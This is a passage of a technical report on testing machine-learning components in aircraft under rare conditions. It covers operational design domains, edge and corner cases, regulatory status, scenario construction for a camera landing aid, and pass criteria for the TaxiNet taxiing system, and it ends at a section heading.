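# Edge-Scenario Testing of Machine-Learning Perception and Control in Aircraft

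## Neural networks in aircraft and why rare conditions are tested separately

Edge-scenario testing checks learned components of aircraft under conditions that seldom occur in flight. A learned component is a part of an aircraft system whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is nearly always a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program tunes the weights until the function's outputs match a large set of examples. The tester lists rare or difficult situations, such as landing into a low sun on a wet runway, recreates each in a simulator or from recorded flights, and counts how often the component breaches a criterion fixed in advance. Developers sometimes report more than a thousand such runs without a failure. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what these networks do on board and why the industry's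 established software checks do not settle it.

### Three functions

Neural networks in aircraft can estimate position from camera images. During an approach, the network takes an image from a forward-facing camera and outputs the pixel coordinates of the runway's corners and a score for whether a runway is in view. Conventional code then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners and the runway's known size. On the ground, a similar network takes an image of the taxiway and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, which a conventional controller uses to steer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes both kinds among the use cases in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning: a visual landing guidance system studied with the company Daedalean, and an automatic taxi system studied with Boeing.

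Collision-avoidance systems work from numbers instead of images. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, takes its advice from a very large table of the best manoeuvres, computed in advance for each combination of positions and speeds. From 2016 on, Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues showed that small neural networks could approximate the table in a fraction of the memory. The version that researchers have studied most has 45 networks and chooses between them based on the previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The chosen network receives the distance and bearing to the other aircraft, its relative heading and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the one with the best score. Related systems for airliners advise climbs and descents.

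In learned flight control, the network is part of the loop that moves the control surfaces. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, write the aircraft's motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the aircraft's state, u is the control command, and f and g are functions that engineers only partly know. In an indirect design, the network estimates f and g from flight data, and a conventional control law uses these estimates to compute the command. In a direct design, the network outputs the command itself by approximating g⁻¹(ẋ_d − f), where x_d is the trajectory the aircraft should follow.

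NASA and Boeing flew both designs on a modified F-15B between 1999 and 2008. According to Emami and colleagues, the early flights used networks trained beforehand to estimate the aircraft's stability and control characteristics. From 2003, the estimates could change during flight, though the flight controls never made full use of them. The direct design, which followed in 2006, improved pitch performance under structural damage, but with control-surface faults the results ranged from a slight gain in pitch rate to occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations. The oscillations arose in the kind of conditions, such as damage and jammed surfaces, for which engineers wanted an adaptive controller.

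### Verifying software that people wrote

Engineers develop conventional airborne software from written requirements. They break each requirement into more detailed ones, write code for those, and record the links from every piece of code to a requirement and from every requirement to a test. They also test abnormal conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among them. The governing standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, which both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept.

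The standard uses structural coverage to check the tests themselves. A tool records which parts of the code run during the requirement-based tests. For moderately critical software, every statement must run at least once. For more critical software, every decision must also go both ways, and at the top level the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that never runs indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that no requirement calls for.

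In conventional software, measuring code coverage helps testers find rare conditions they haven't tested. For example, if a warning function has a branch for "landing gear up below 500 feet", that branch runs only when a test puts the aircraft in that situation. Until then, the coverage report lists the branch as unexecuted, which alerts the tester to a case they might have missed.

A neural network has almost no branches of this kind. Each layer multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, typically sets negative sums to zero and passes the result on, and the same loops run whether the image shows a clear noon or fog at dusk. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. The stricter criteria add little, because the one decision in the loop, whether a sum falls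 below zero, will normally go both ways many times across the many sums computed for a single image. Structural coverage can still expose a mistake in the code that executes the network, but it cannot show which situations the tests have left out, because what the network does in fog depends on the weights, and every test exercises the weights.

The other two pillars also weaken. Nobody can write "shall" statements that specify which patterns of pixels make up a runway, which is largely why engineers train a network instead. The training examples then carry part of the specification. Individual weights also do not correspond to any requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies for aviation equipment, identifies this as the gap in current practice, because the machine produces the low-level design and engineers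 cannot trace it directly to a functional need. The two bodies had already described the problem in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a gap analysis of why the existing standards are not reliable for such systems.

### How severe a failure would be

How much evidence a regulator expects depends on how much harm a failure could do. For large aeroplanes, EASA's AMC 25.1309 gives an accepted means of complying with the general safety rule for aircraft systems. It and the FAA's guidance for transport aircraft use the same four classes of failure. The last column gives the usual development assurance level for each class. This level is a letter that sets how rigorous the development process must be.

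| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Target, average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | below 10⁻³, for reference only | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, discomfort or possible injuries | below 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | below 10⁻⁷ | B |
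| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | below 10⁻⁹ | A |

These figures are order-of-magnitude values. One event in 10⁹ hours is one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no test campaign can measure such a rate directly.

Engineers do not normally apply these rates to conventional software. A coding error is a design mistake that is either present from the start or not, and the assurance letter determines how thoroughly the developer must look for it. This scheme suits learned components poorly because they can have an error rate even when the code is flawless. A correctly implemented network may still misplace the runway in one image in several thousand. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has therefore told industry that applicants should state a model's expected error and the statistical confidence behind it. Any such figure applies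 to a particular mix of conditions, and the error rate may change if there are more night landings or more snow.

### The operational design domain and its rare corners

That mix is part of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. The glossary of EASA's 2024 concept paper defines the ODD as a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, along with the dependencies between them. For a landing camera, the parameters might include visibility, sun angle, runway surface, distance to the threshold and sideways offset, and the permitted offset might shrink as the aircraft gets closer. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written partly to inform the FAA, defines the ODD more abstractly as the description of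 the component's input space captured in its requirements. This definition does not mention a distribution, which is needed to tell which values are rare.

EASA defines its two key terms, edge case and corner case, by rarity. An edge case is a situation in which one ODD parameter takes a rare value, meaning one with low representation in that parameter's distribution. A corner case involves at least two parameters, each at a rare value. Neither definition refers to the limits of a range, although the words suggest the edges and corners of a box and engineers often use them that way.

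A condition can be an edge case on one reading but not the other. If an operator's runways are nearly all either 30 or 45 metres wide, a 37-metre runway is an edge case on EASA's definition even though it is in the middle of the range. Where the visibility scale ends at "10 km or more", the value at the boundary may well be the most common. A test plan needs both kinds of case, under different names, because testing only the limits would miss the 37-metre runway, and testing only rare values might miss what happens exactly at the limit of the ODD.

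The definition of a corner case also excludes rare combinations of common values, because it requires each value to be rare on its own. For example, low sun and a wet runway are each common enough, but the two together, with glare coming off the surface, may be uncommon and hard for a camera. Read literally, the glossary defines this combination as neither an edge case nor a corner case. It would therefore count as nominal data, as does anything else inside the ODD that the glossary doesn't single out. The glossary also sets no threshold for "rarely", so whoever writes the test plan has to choose one and defend it.

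Three neighbouring entries mark what falls outside:

- An infeasible corner case is a combination that the intended function does not include, so it lies outside the ODD.
- An outlier is a data point beyond the range of at least one parameter.
- A novelty fits every parameter in the ODD as written but would have fallen outside if the developer had included a parameter that is missing. If nobody listed volcanic ash, an image taken through ash can look, on paper, like an image taken in good visibility.

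Usage is looser outside the glossary. Even EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, advises authorities to ask whether validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", but does not say how edge-case conditions differ from abnormal ones. The rest of this report uses edge case and corner case as the glossary defines them. An edge scenario is a fully specified test run that contains either, and a suite is the fixed set of scenarios on which a developer reports a result.

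Rare conditions are tested separately because they make up too small a share of ordinary flights to have much effect on a network's overall score, even in a large sample. EASA calls a data set representative when the distribution of its key characteristics resembles that of the real inputs, so values that are rare in operation are also rare in a representative data set. If a condition affects one approach in 1,000, about ten of 10,000 randomly drawn approach images will show it. A network that fails on all ten and succeeds on the rest still scores 99.9%. For a corner case that combines two independent values, each occurring once in 100 approaches, the expected number of images is one, and there is a 37% chance that the set contains none.

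EASA's definition of robustness separates generalisation, which concerns new data from the same distribution as the training set, from robustness in adverse conditions, which covers edge and corner cases, data from other distributions, and inputs that an attacker has manipulated. A suite of edge scenarios tests robustness in adverse conditions. It deliberately over-represents rare conditions, so its pass rate does not estimate the failure rate in service.

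### The rules in late 2026

No aviation regulation in force in Europe or the United States yet contains detailed requirements specific to learned components. An applicant must instead meet the general airworthiness code, which applies to every system, and whatever requirements the authority attaches to the individual project.

In Europe the working text is still Issue 2 of the concept paper, from March 2024. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and expressly not as definitive guidance. It covers Level 1 (assistance to a human) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming). These levels describe how work is divided between person and machine and are unrelated to the assurance letters. The paper gains legal force when it is applied through special conditions, which bind the project concerned. EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 (2023) reports that certification projects already apply the concept papers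 this way. EASA (2026) proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and held a consultation on it until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation), in which the human may be remote or absent.

Formal rulemaking is proceeding separately. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to individual aviation domains. The NPA is not binding until that process ends.

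The industry standard, which a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is drafting as ARP6983/ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the two organisations were aiming for June 2026, with some 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot still to work through. In June 2026 the annual report of EUROCAE (2026) listed the document among standards under development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still marks it as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The standard would gain official standing when the FAA and EASA recognise it as a means of compliance, as they did with DO-178C; publication alone would not make it compulsory. Bezzecchi and colleagues record reservations at both agencies. EASA is concerned about the timetable, while the FAA has the more fundamental objection that the draft concentrates on the development process at the expense of evaluating the finished model.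 The FAA would rely more on tests of the deployed component.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out a strategy without detailed rules. The agency prefers to learn from individual projects, using issue papers that record how each applicant will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a Collins Aerospace function in which a compact neural network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function was chosen because it is level D, meaning a failure would have only minor consequences, but the FAA still required the network to meet that level's full assurance requirements.

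For now, all these authorities and committees keep learned components out of the functions whose failure would be most severe. EASA will at first accept only applications with no learned component at assurance level A or B. The draft standard goes no higher than level C, and the FAA is starting with low-criticality functions such as the Collins one. A learned controller with sole authority over an airliner's control surfaces would belong at level A, so this path excludes it. Learning in flight, as on the F-15B, is also excluded. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the NPA does not permit it in certified environments, and the draft standard covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment.

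The texts require tests and data to cover the ODD but don't specify how completely. EASA considers a data set complete if it "sufficiently" covers the entire ODD, as measured against data quality requirements that the applicant writes. The FAA's counterpart, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list under data completeness, is that modelling data must cover the domain of valid inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, identifies defining the ODD itself as a remaining challenge, on which EASA's framework offers only limited guidance.

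None of these documents appears to specify how many scenarios to test, for edge cases or otherwise. Agogino and colleagues catalogue the kinds of evidence a certification might need, but state that they do not consider how much would be sufficient for a given level of criticality. Developers who report testing a thousand edge scenarios have therefore chosen that number themselves, and usually the list of conditions the scenarios are based on.

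## Listing the edge scenarios

To list the edge scenarios, the tester turns a table of conditions into a set of test runs that another team could repeat exactly. The tester names the parameters of the ODD, gives each a range, and marks rare values and limits. The tester then records which parameters depend on each other and removes combinations that cannot occur. Any condition lost during these steps will not be tested.

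### Naming the parameters and setting their ranges

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as rain, temperature and brightness, lie outside the aircraft. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters specify which faults and how much wear the component must tolerate. A list based only on weather and geometry would leave out system health, even though dirt on a lens can degrade an image as badly as rain.

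Kaakai and colleagues take a data-centred approach to the operational design domain (ODD). They treat it as a region in the space of all parameter values and classify each data point by its place in that region, whereas the car industry usually builds an ODD from driving scenarios. They wrote the categories as groundwork for the draft standard ARP6983/ED-324. They define an edge case as a point on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its minimum or maximum, while EASA's glossary defines it by rarity. Their formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter at an extreme, which would make every edge case a corner case, but their examples use two.

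*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* adapts a six-layer model from the car industry to find the parameters. The developer divides the surroundings into layers and examines each one, then follows the signal from the object to the sensor and notes everything that affects it. For a landing camera, the signal travels from the runway surface through the air and the lens to the image sensor. The developer lists each parameter in a table with its range, its distribution, the sensor that supplies it, and whether the ODD includes it. Developers assume that a parameter missing from the table has no effect, and they must check that assumption later.

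Cameras add a difficulty, because the ODD describes aircraft positions and the network receives only pixels. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, translated one into the other. They set ranges for six geometric parameters (distance, two path angles, yaw, pitch and roll) and used the camera's optics to work out where in the image a runway could appear. They then grouped the visual elements by their importance to a human observer:

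- The runway's four-sided outline and main markings are essential.
- A control tower or tyre marks help, but a runway may lack them.
- The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference.
- Cars and a central divider show that the object is a motorway.

Each group suggests test conditions, such as a runway without tyre marks, the same approach in another season, or a motorway where a runway might be expected.

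Cappi and colleagues tried the method on LARD, an open set of landing images taken mainly from Google Earth. They checked that the aircraft positions filled the permitted approach cone and that the training and test images had similar distributions. The checks showed that the set has few images in which the runway fills much of the frame, as it does close to touchdown. They left for later work the question of whether the synthetic images resemble real ones closely enough.

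Even correctly chosen parameters can have the wrong ranges. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off function specified for speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Either the designers excluded these aircraft deliberately, or they missed a requirement that will be discovered only in service. In the second case, the real limit is nearer Mach 0.5, and a limit scenario at Mach 0.4 would test an ordinary take-off.

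In the same example, there is too little data from below sea level to train on, so the network's range starts at 0 feet. The component around it, which includes the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, must still work down to −1,300 feet. A take-off at sea level is therefore at the edge of the network's range but well inside the component's. Tests below sea level check whether the component keeps the input from the network and switches to another method. A scenario record should state whether its limits are those of the network or the component.

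### Rare values, dependencies and exclusions

To mark rare values, the tester needs the distribution of each parameter in the intended operation and a threshold for rarity, such as fewer than one approach in 100. Limits need scenarios just inside and just outside the range, which are hard to place precisely. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which enlarges the landing data set, reports that the same coordinates correspond to slightly different places in different simulators. Pitch, roll and yaw also affect one another when a program applies them in turn. A position set just inside a limit can therefore end up outside it. The paper adds a labelled band around the ODD for such cases, and a tester should recalculate every limit scenario after producing it.

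The tester then records where the allowed range of one parameter depends on another. In LARD 2.0, the aircraft may roll up to 30° when it is between 6,000 and 4,500 metres from the runway threshold, up to 15° between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and up to 10° within 2,500 metres. A single range for all distances would either allow a 30° bank just before touchdown or forbid an ordinary turn several kilometres out.

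Dependencies also create new corners. A roll of 15° at 2,500 metres is at the limit of what the ODD permits, though neither value is at the end of its overall range. A tester who combines only the overall minimums and maximums will miss this combination. Kaakai and colleagues note that an ODD with a rounded boundary has no feasible corner cases under their definition, so marking rare values separately is also useful for such an ODD.

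The last step is to exclude combinations, and each exclusion needs a written reason. In the take-off example, Mach 0 at 15,000 feet is an infeasible corner case because no airport has a runway that high. Some reasons hold only at certain airports. At an airport at 50° north, a tester can exclude sun glare on a northbound approach because a low sun is never due north there. The same exclusion would be wrong at Tromsø, inside the Arctic Circle, where the midnight sun in June is low and due north.

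The reason for excluding a scenario determines what should happen to it. If the combination is physically impossible, the tester can delete it. If it is possible but outside the intended function, an aircraft may still encounter it, so the scenario then tests whether the component detects that it is outside its ODD. If the simulator cannot produce the condition, the entry stays on the list as untested. The table format in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* marks exclusions but has no column for the reason, so a test plan should add one.

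### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

People find it hard to write down dependencies between many parameters. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, calculate the ODD from records instead. Each record is a point xᵢ whose coordinates are the parameter values at one moment. The program first removes repeats by dividing the space into cells as fine as the recording equipment can resolve and keeping one record per cell. It then gives each remaining record a bell-shaped function:

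αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The function equals 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets how fast it falls along each parameter, and the program calculates it from the distance to the nearest other record. A single score then combines all the functions:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. The program uses held-out valid records to set ζ so that the probability of a new valid record falling outside the ODD is at most a chosen value, such as 10%. If the data include conditions known to be outside the ODD, the program narrows the bell curves around them until α is below a small limit at all of those conditions.

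This method can follow gaps in the data. A simpler method, the convex hull, uses the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the records, so it includes any hole in the middle. Christensen and colleagues compared the two on points from a region they had excluded from a collision-avoidance domain. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points. Their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when the program had examples from the excluded region.

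The method was also tested on artificial shapes and on two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one vertical (622,110 records) and one horizontal (385,925 records). The true operational design domain (ODD) was known, so the results could be checked. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were in the ODD. However, with the threshold set for a 10% exclusion rate, it recognised only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain.

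That is a serious weakness for finding edge scenarios, because the method is most likely to leave out rare conditions, which have few records. The authors also warn that the derived ODD will include any unsafe conditions found in the records, and they intend the method to support expert work.

The calculation is more useful for comparison with an ODD written by experts. If the experts include a condition that is missing from the records, that condition is a candidate for an edge scenario. A recorded condition outside the experts' ranges may mean that a limit is wrong, as with the cargo aircraft.

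### Four sources of entries

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ODD description | Limits, rare values and their combinations | Parameters without a row, and how much harm a failure would do |
| Hazard analysis | Conditions, rare or common, in which an error would be dangerous | Errors whose cause inside the network nobody can foresee |
| Incident and flight records | Real coincidences and sequences of events | Events that have not happened yet or that no instrument recorded |
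| Expert judgement | Practical knowledge that is in no document | Conditions that people do not notice or find easy |

The ODD description is the most systematic source of edge scenarios, because a tester can go through the table row by row. But it gives every row equal weight, so a runway slope at its limit gets the same attention as a sun angle that blinds the camera.

In hazard analysis, the analyst lists the ways a function can go wrong and works back to the conditions that could cause each one. A landing aid, for example, might give no position, a late one, or a wrong one without an alert. The position could be wrong at an airport with parallel runways, where the network might locate the wrong runway. A search for rare values would miss this condition because parallel runways are common.

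The analysis can also reveal conditions that disable both the component and its safeguard. For example, a low sun dazzles both the camera and the pilot who is supposed to notice the camera's error. The method is weaker for failures inside the network, because analysts can rarely trace in advance how a particular ground texture would cause the network to misplace a runway corner.

*Enhanced Fault Detection and Diagnosis Solutions for Air Data Systems* (Goupil, 2026), an Airbus document written for EASA, lists scenarios for testing programs that detect when several airspeed, altitude or angle-of-attack sensors fail together. The scenarios contain no sensor fault, so the programs must not raise an alarm. Some come from flight-test recordings, including flight close to the stall. Others are manoeuvres adapted from tests of the flight control laws, such as holding the stick fully back for ten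 seconds. The wind changes come from certification guidance and include a wind that reaches 90 knots in 190 seconds.

Because the theoretical wind profiles are limited, Goupil adds four reconstructed from events in service. In one of these events, a cloud passage of three to four seconds injured cabin crew. The list also includes a very long, steady cruise, to check that a program does not slowly drift or become stuck at a limit. Every value in that scenario is ordinary and only the duration is demanding, so a table of ranges might never suggest it.

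Goupil says there are too many possible combinations to list exhaustively. Many of the entries are also templates, which become scenarios only when each variable has a value. The stick manoeuvres, for example, call for "different combinations" of weight, centre of gravity, flap setting, altitude and speed. Testers must decide separately how many combinations to run.

Records are also biased because pilots divert or break off an approach in bad conditions, which leaves the fewest recordings where a landing would have been hardest. Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps. EASA expects experts in the aircraft system and experts in the learned component to review the parameters, ranges and dependencies. Both are needed because a pilot may know that one runway floods at its northern end, while a machine-learning engineer may know that the training images contain no flooded runways.

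### A worked example: a camera-based landing aid

Suppose a landing aid finds the runway's corners in a camera image and shows the crew their position. The table below takes its ranges for distance, path angles and roll from Bougacha and colleagues. The other figures are illustrative, and "rare" means fewer than one in 100 of an imaginary operator's approaches. The table omits yaw and pitch for brevity.

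| Parameter | Range in the ODD | Rare values | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold | 280 to 6,000 m | none; test the limits | – |
| Path angles | lateral ±3°, vertical 1.8° to 5.2° | lateral beyond ±2° | – |
| Roll | ±30°, ±15° or ±10° | beyond ±8° in the last 2,500 m | distance |
| Angle between sun and camera axis | 0° to 180° | below 10° | runway heading, latitude, date, time |
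| Visibility | 1,500 m to 10 km or more | below 3,000 m | rain |
| Rain | 0 to 10 mm per hour | above 4 mm per hour | – |
| Runway surface | dry, wet, standing water, patchy snow | standing water, patchy snow | recent rain, temperature |
| Runway markings | fresh, worn, partly hidden | partly hidden | surface, tyre rubber |
| Runway slope | −2% to +2% | beyond ±1.5% | the runway chosen |
| Lens area covered by dirt | 0 to 5% | above 2% | season, time since cleaning |

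From the table alone, a tester might combine a low sun with standing water because both are rare, but hazard analysis is needed to identify which version of that combination matters. The worst outcome is a wrong position without an alert, so the tester looks for conditions that could hide the markings around the aiming point, the spot on the runway towards which the aircraft descends.

On a 3° approach, the crew sees the aiming point 3° below the horizon all the way down. The sun's reflection in still water on a level surface appears as far below the horizon as the sun is above it. If the sun is straight ahead and 3° high, its reflection therefore stays on the aiming point throughout the approach. With the sun at 10°, the reflection falls short of the runway throughout the permitted range of distances. A scenario labelled only "low sun, wet runway", without the sun's position, could miss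 the effect.

The complete record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | GL-014, for issue 3 of the network's ODD |
| Place and time | Fictional runway at 50° north, true heading 266°; 20 March, 17:41 local solar time |
| Flight path | From 3,000 m to 280 m at 70 m/s; lateral angle 0°, vertical angle 3°; roll, yaw and pitch 0° |
| Light and weather | Sun 3° from the camera axis; visibility above 10 km; no rain |
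| Runway | Standing water from a shower 20 minutes earlier; fresh markings; slope 0% |
| Camera | Dirt on 0.5% of the lens |
| Class | Corner case, with rare values for sun angle and surface |
| Source | ODD table and hazard analysis |
| Reason for inclusion | The sun's reflection covers the aiming point and may hide the markings |
| Linked hazard | H-2: wrong position without an alert. The same glare makes it harder for the crew to notice |
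| Feasibility check | Calculated sun position matches the place, date and runway heading |
| Related records | GL-015: same run on a dry runway. GL-016: same run with dirt on 3% of the lens |
| Pass criterion | Reference to a criterion written before the run |

Related records help to explain a failure. If the network fails on GL-014 and passes on GL-015, the water is the likely cause. If it fails on both, the direct sunlight is probably enough to cause the failure. The place and time in each record prevent a simulator from putting the sun where it could never be.

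The combination of 2,000-metre visibility and a camera 5,000 metres from the runway should also stay on the list. The camera cannot see the runway at that distance, but in fog a network might still report one. The correct output for this scenario is "no runway in view".

### How lists go wrong

Some lists omit a parameter that matters. In a take-off example from Kaakai and colleagues, the ODD includes only altitude and Mach number. Mach number also depends on air temperature, because sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. On a hot day, the network may receive values that look ordinary and give a response meant for other conditions. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring in flight may not catch this, since developers who could detect the missing feature would already have made it a parameter. Developers can check for omissions by looking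 at failures in conditions listed as ordinary. If those failures share a feature, it may need its own row.

Testers can also wrongly assume that what is hard for a pilot is hard for a network. A runway that slopes upwards makes pilots feel they are too high, so they may descend too low. This illusion doesn't affect a network that only marks the runway's corners, but the code that uses those corners to calculate the aircraft's position will get it wrong if it assumes the runway is flat.

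Scenes that are easy for a pilot can also be hard for a network. A newly resurfaced runway is easy for a pilot to see, but a network may have learned to rely on tyre marks, or on a surface texture that people hardly notice. In the LARD images filmed from real cockpits, the runway tends to sit towards the lower right because of the camera's position. Few pilots would list this as a difficulty, but it could be one for a network trained on centred runways. Cappi and colleagues suggest collecting the objects that a network mistakes for runways and using them to extend the list of misleading features. Automated search can add more such cases.

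Near-duplicates inflate the number of scenarios on a list. Cappi and colleagues warn that thousands of images of one runway will be very similar, while a few dozen may contain too few edge cases. LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images, but its plan called for only about 29,400 aircraft positions, 30 at each of roughly 980 runways. Each position was rendered in up to five image sources, which is a useful check on the simulators but does not add a new flight condition. A test plan can prevent double counting by setting the smallest difference that makes a scenario new. Dirt on 3.0% of a lens and dirt on 3.1% would then count as one scenario. Christensen and colleagues use their cells in a similar way and keep the number of merged records as separate evidence of coverage.

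The most serious mistakes come from exclusions made for convenience. Cappi and colleagues restricted their ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They did not consider the restriction critical, and a later link to Microsoft Flight Simulator removed the technical reason for it. Bougacha and colleagues still kept to good weather in 2026 so they could compare image sources, some of which cannot show rain or darkness. A later landing study, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), also uses an ODD limited to clear daylight. These choices are reasonable in research, but a test suite built on the same ODD would contain no fog, rain or night landings.

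The original LARD also covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. The new version includes multi-runway airports. It starts from the world's 300 busiest airports but drops 40 whose satellite images were too poor, and some of those may be difficult places to land.

EASA allows a component's ODD to be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft system operates, so that the network is used only where it performs as required. This can be a sound safety measure, but a developer can also use it to improve a pass rate by removing the conditions in which the network fails. Aircraft will still encounter those conditions, so the list should keep each one, with the date and reason for its removal and a scenario that tests whether the component detects the condition and stops giving guidance.

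## Deciding what counts as a failure

A failure is a breach of a pass criterion that the tester wrote down before the test. Without one, a report of "no failures in 1,000 runs" doesn't rule out any behaviour. Suppose a taxiing network steers a simulated aircraft through 1,000 scenarios, and in six of them the aircraft strays between 1.5 and 1.9 metres from the centreline. The suite has six failures if the limit is 1.5 metres and none if it is 2 metres. Either limit might be defensible, but a tester who sets the limit after seeing the recordings can always choose one that gives no failures.

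An applicant who simulates the worst undetected errors in satellite landing guidance should state the number of cases, the variables and the pass/fail criteria beforehand in the certification plan, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems*. A usable criterion specifies a quantity, its limit, the period over which the limit applies and the source of the true value. The tester must also decide whether the limit applies to the network or to the aircraft.

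### Output errors, breaches and hazards

An output error is a difference between the network's estimate and the true value, such as an estimated offset of 3 metres when the real one is 1 metre. A system breach occurs when the aircraft goes outside its limits while steered by the network, the controller and any backup together. The severity classes rate only hazards, which are conditions that could lead to injury or damage.

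A large output error may never cause a breach. For example, an aircraft is taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera that delivers ten images a second. Glare in one image makes the network place the aircraft 8 metres from the centreline when it is actually on the line. The controller begins to steer, but the next estimate, a tenth of a second later, is correct, and the controller steers back. Even if the error turned the aircraft by 1° for a whole second, the aircraft would move less than 10 centimetres sideways.

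Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is 1.6 metres further to the right than it really is in every image. The controller steers until the estimated offset is zero, so the aircraft settles 1.6 metres to the left of the centreline. This network's largest single error is one-fifth that of the network with the glare problem, but only this network causes the aircraft to breach a 1.5-metre limit. A monitor that detects sudden jumps would also miss this constant error.

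Whether a breach is hazardous depends on the surroundings. An offset of 1.6 metres does no harm on a runway 45 metres wide, but it might on a narrow taxiway near a parked aircraft's wing. A hazard can also arise without a breach, as when an aircraft follows the centreline perfectly onto a runway where another aircraft is landing. The tester should therefore check that each hazard in the hazard analysis would breach at least one criterion.

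Tests on still images can reveal only output errors. To observe a breach, the tester needs a closed-loop test, in which the component's output moves the aircraft and so changes the component's next input. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera on the right wing to steer along a runway centreline. They counted failures by where the aircraft went. To trace the cause, they repeated the failing runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then always met the criterion, so the network was at fault, not the controller.

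### TaxiNet's two criteria

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline throughout. To vary the scenarios, Fremont and colleagues also let the aircraft start up to 8 metres away, already in breach of that requirement. For those runs they required it to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

They wrote both criteria in metric temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold at stated times:

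φ_always = □(|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

φ_eventually = ◊[0,10] □(|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

- φ (phi) is the name of the criterion.
- CTE is the cross-track error, the aircraft's offset to the left or right of the centreline in metres. The bars mean the size of the offset, whichever side it is on.
- □ means "at every moment from now to the end of the run".
- ◊[0,10] means "at some moment between 0 and 10 seconds from now".

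The notation makes clear how to judge cases that the English sentence leaves open. Suppose the aircraft enters the band after 4 seconds, leaves it after 7 and returns for good after 9. It passes φ_eventually because it returns for good within the first 10 seconds. The criterion therefore requires the aircraft to be in the band from the tenth second to the thirtieth. An aircraft that swung 15 metres wide at the start would also pass if it got back in time. To rule this out, a tester must add another limit, such as □(|CTE| ≤ 10).

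A formula can also contain mistakes. Fremont and colleagues write CTE without absolute-value bars, although their offsets run from −8 to 8 metres. They evidently meant the distance from the centreline, but a program that used the formula as printed would pass an aircraft at −5 metres, because −5 is less than 1.5.

They limited the starting positions and angles so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds. Without these limits, some runs would have failed whatever the network did.

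### The robustness value

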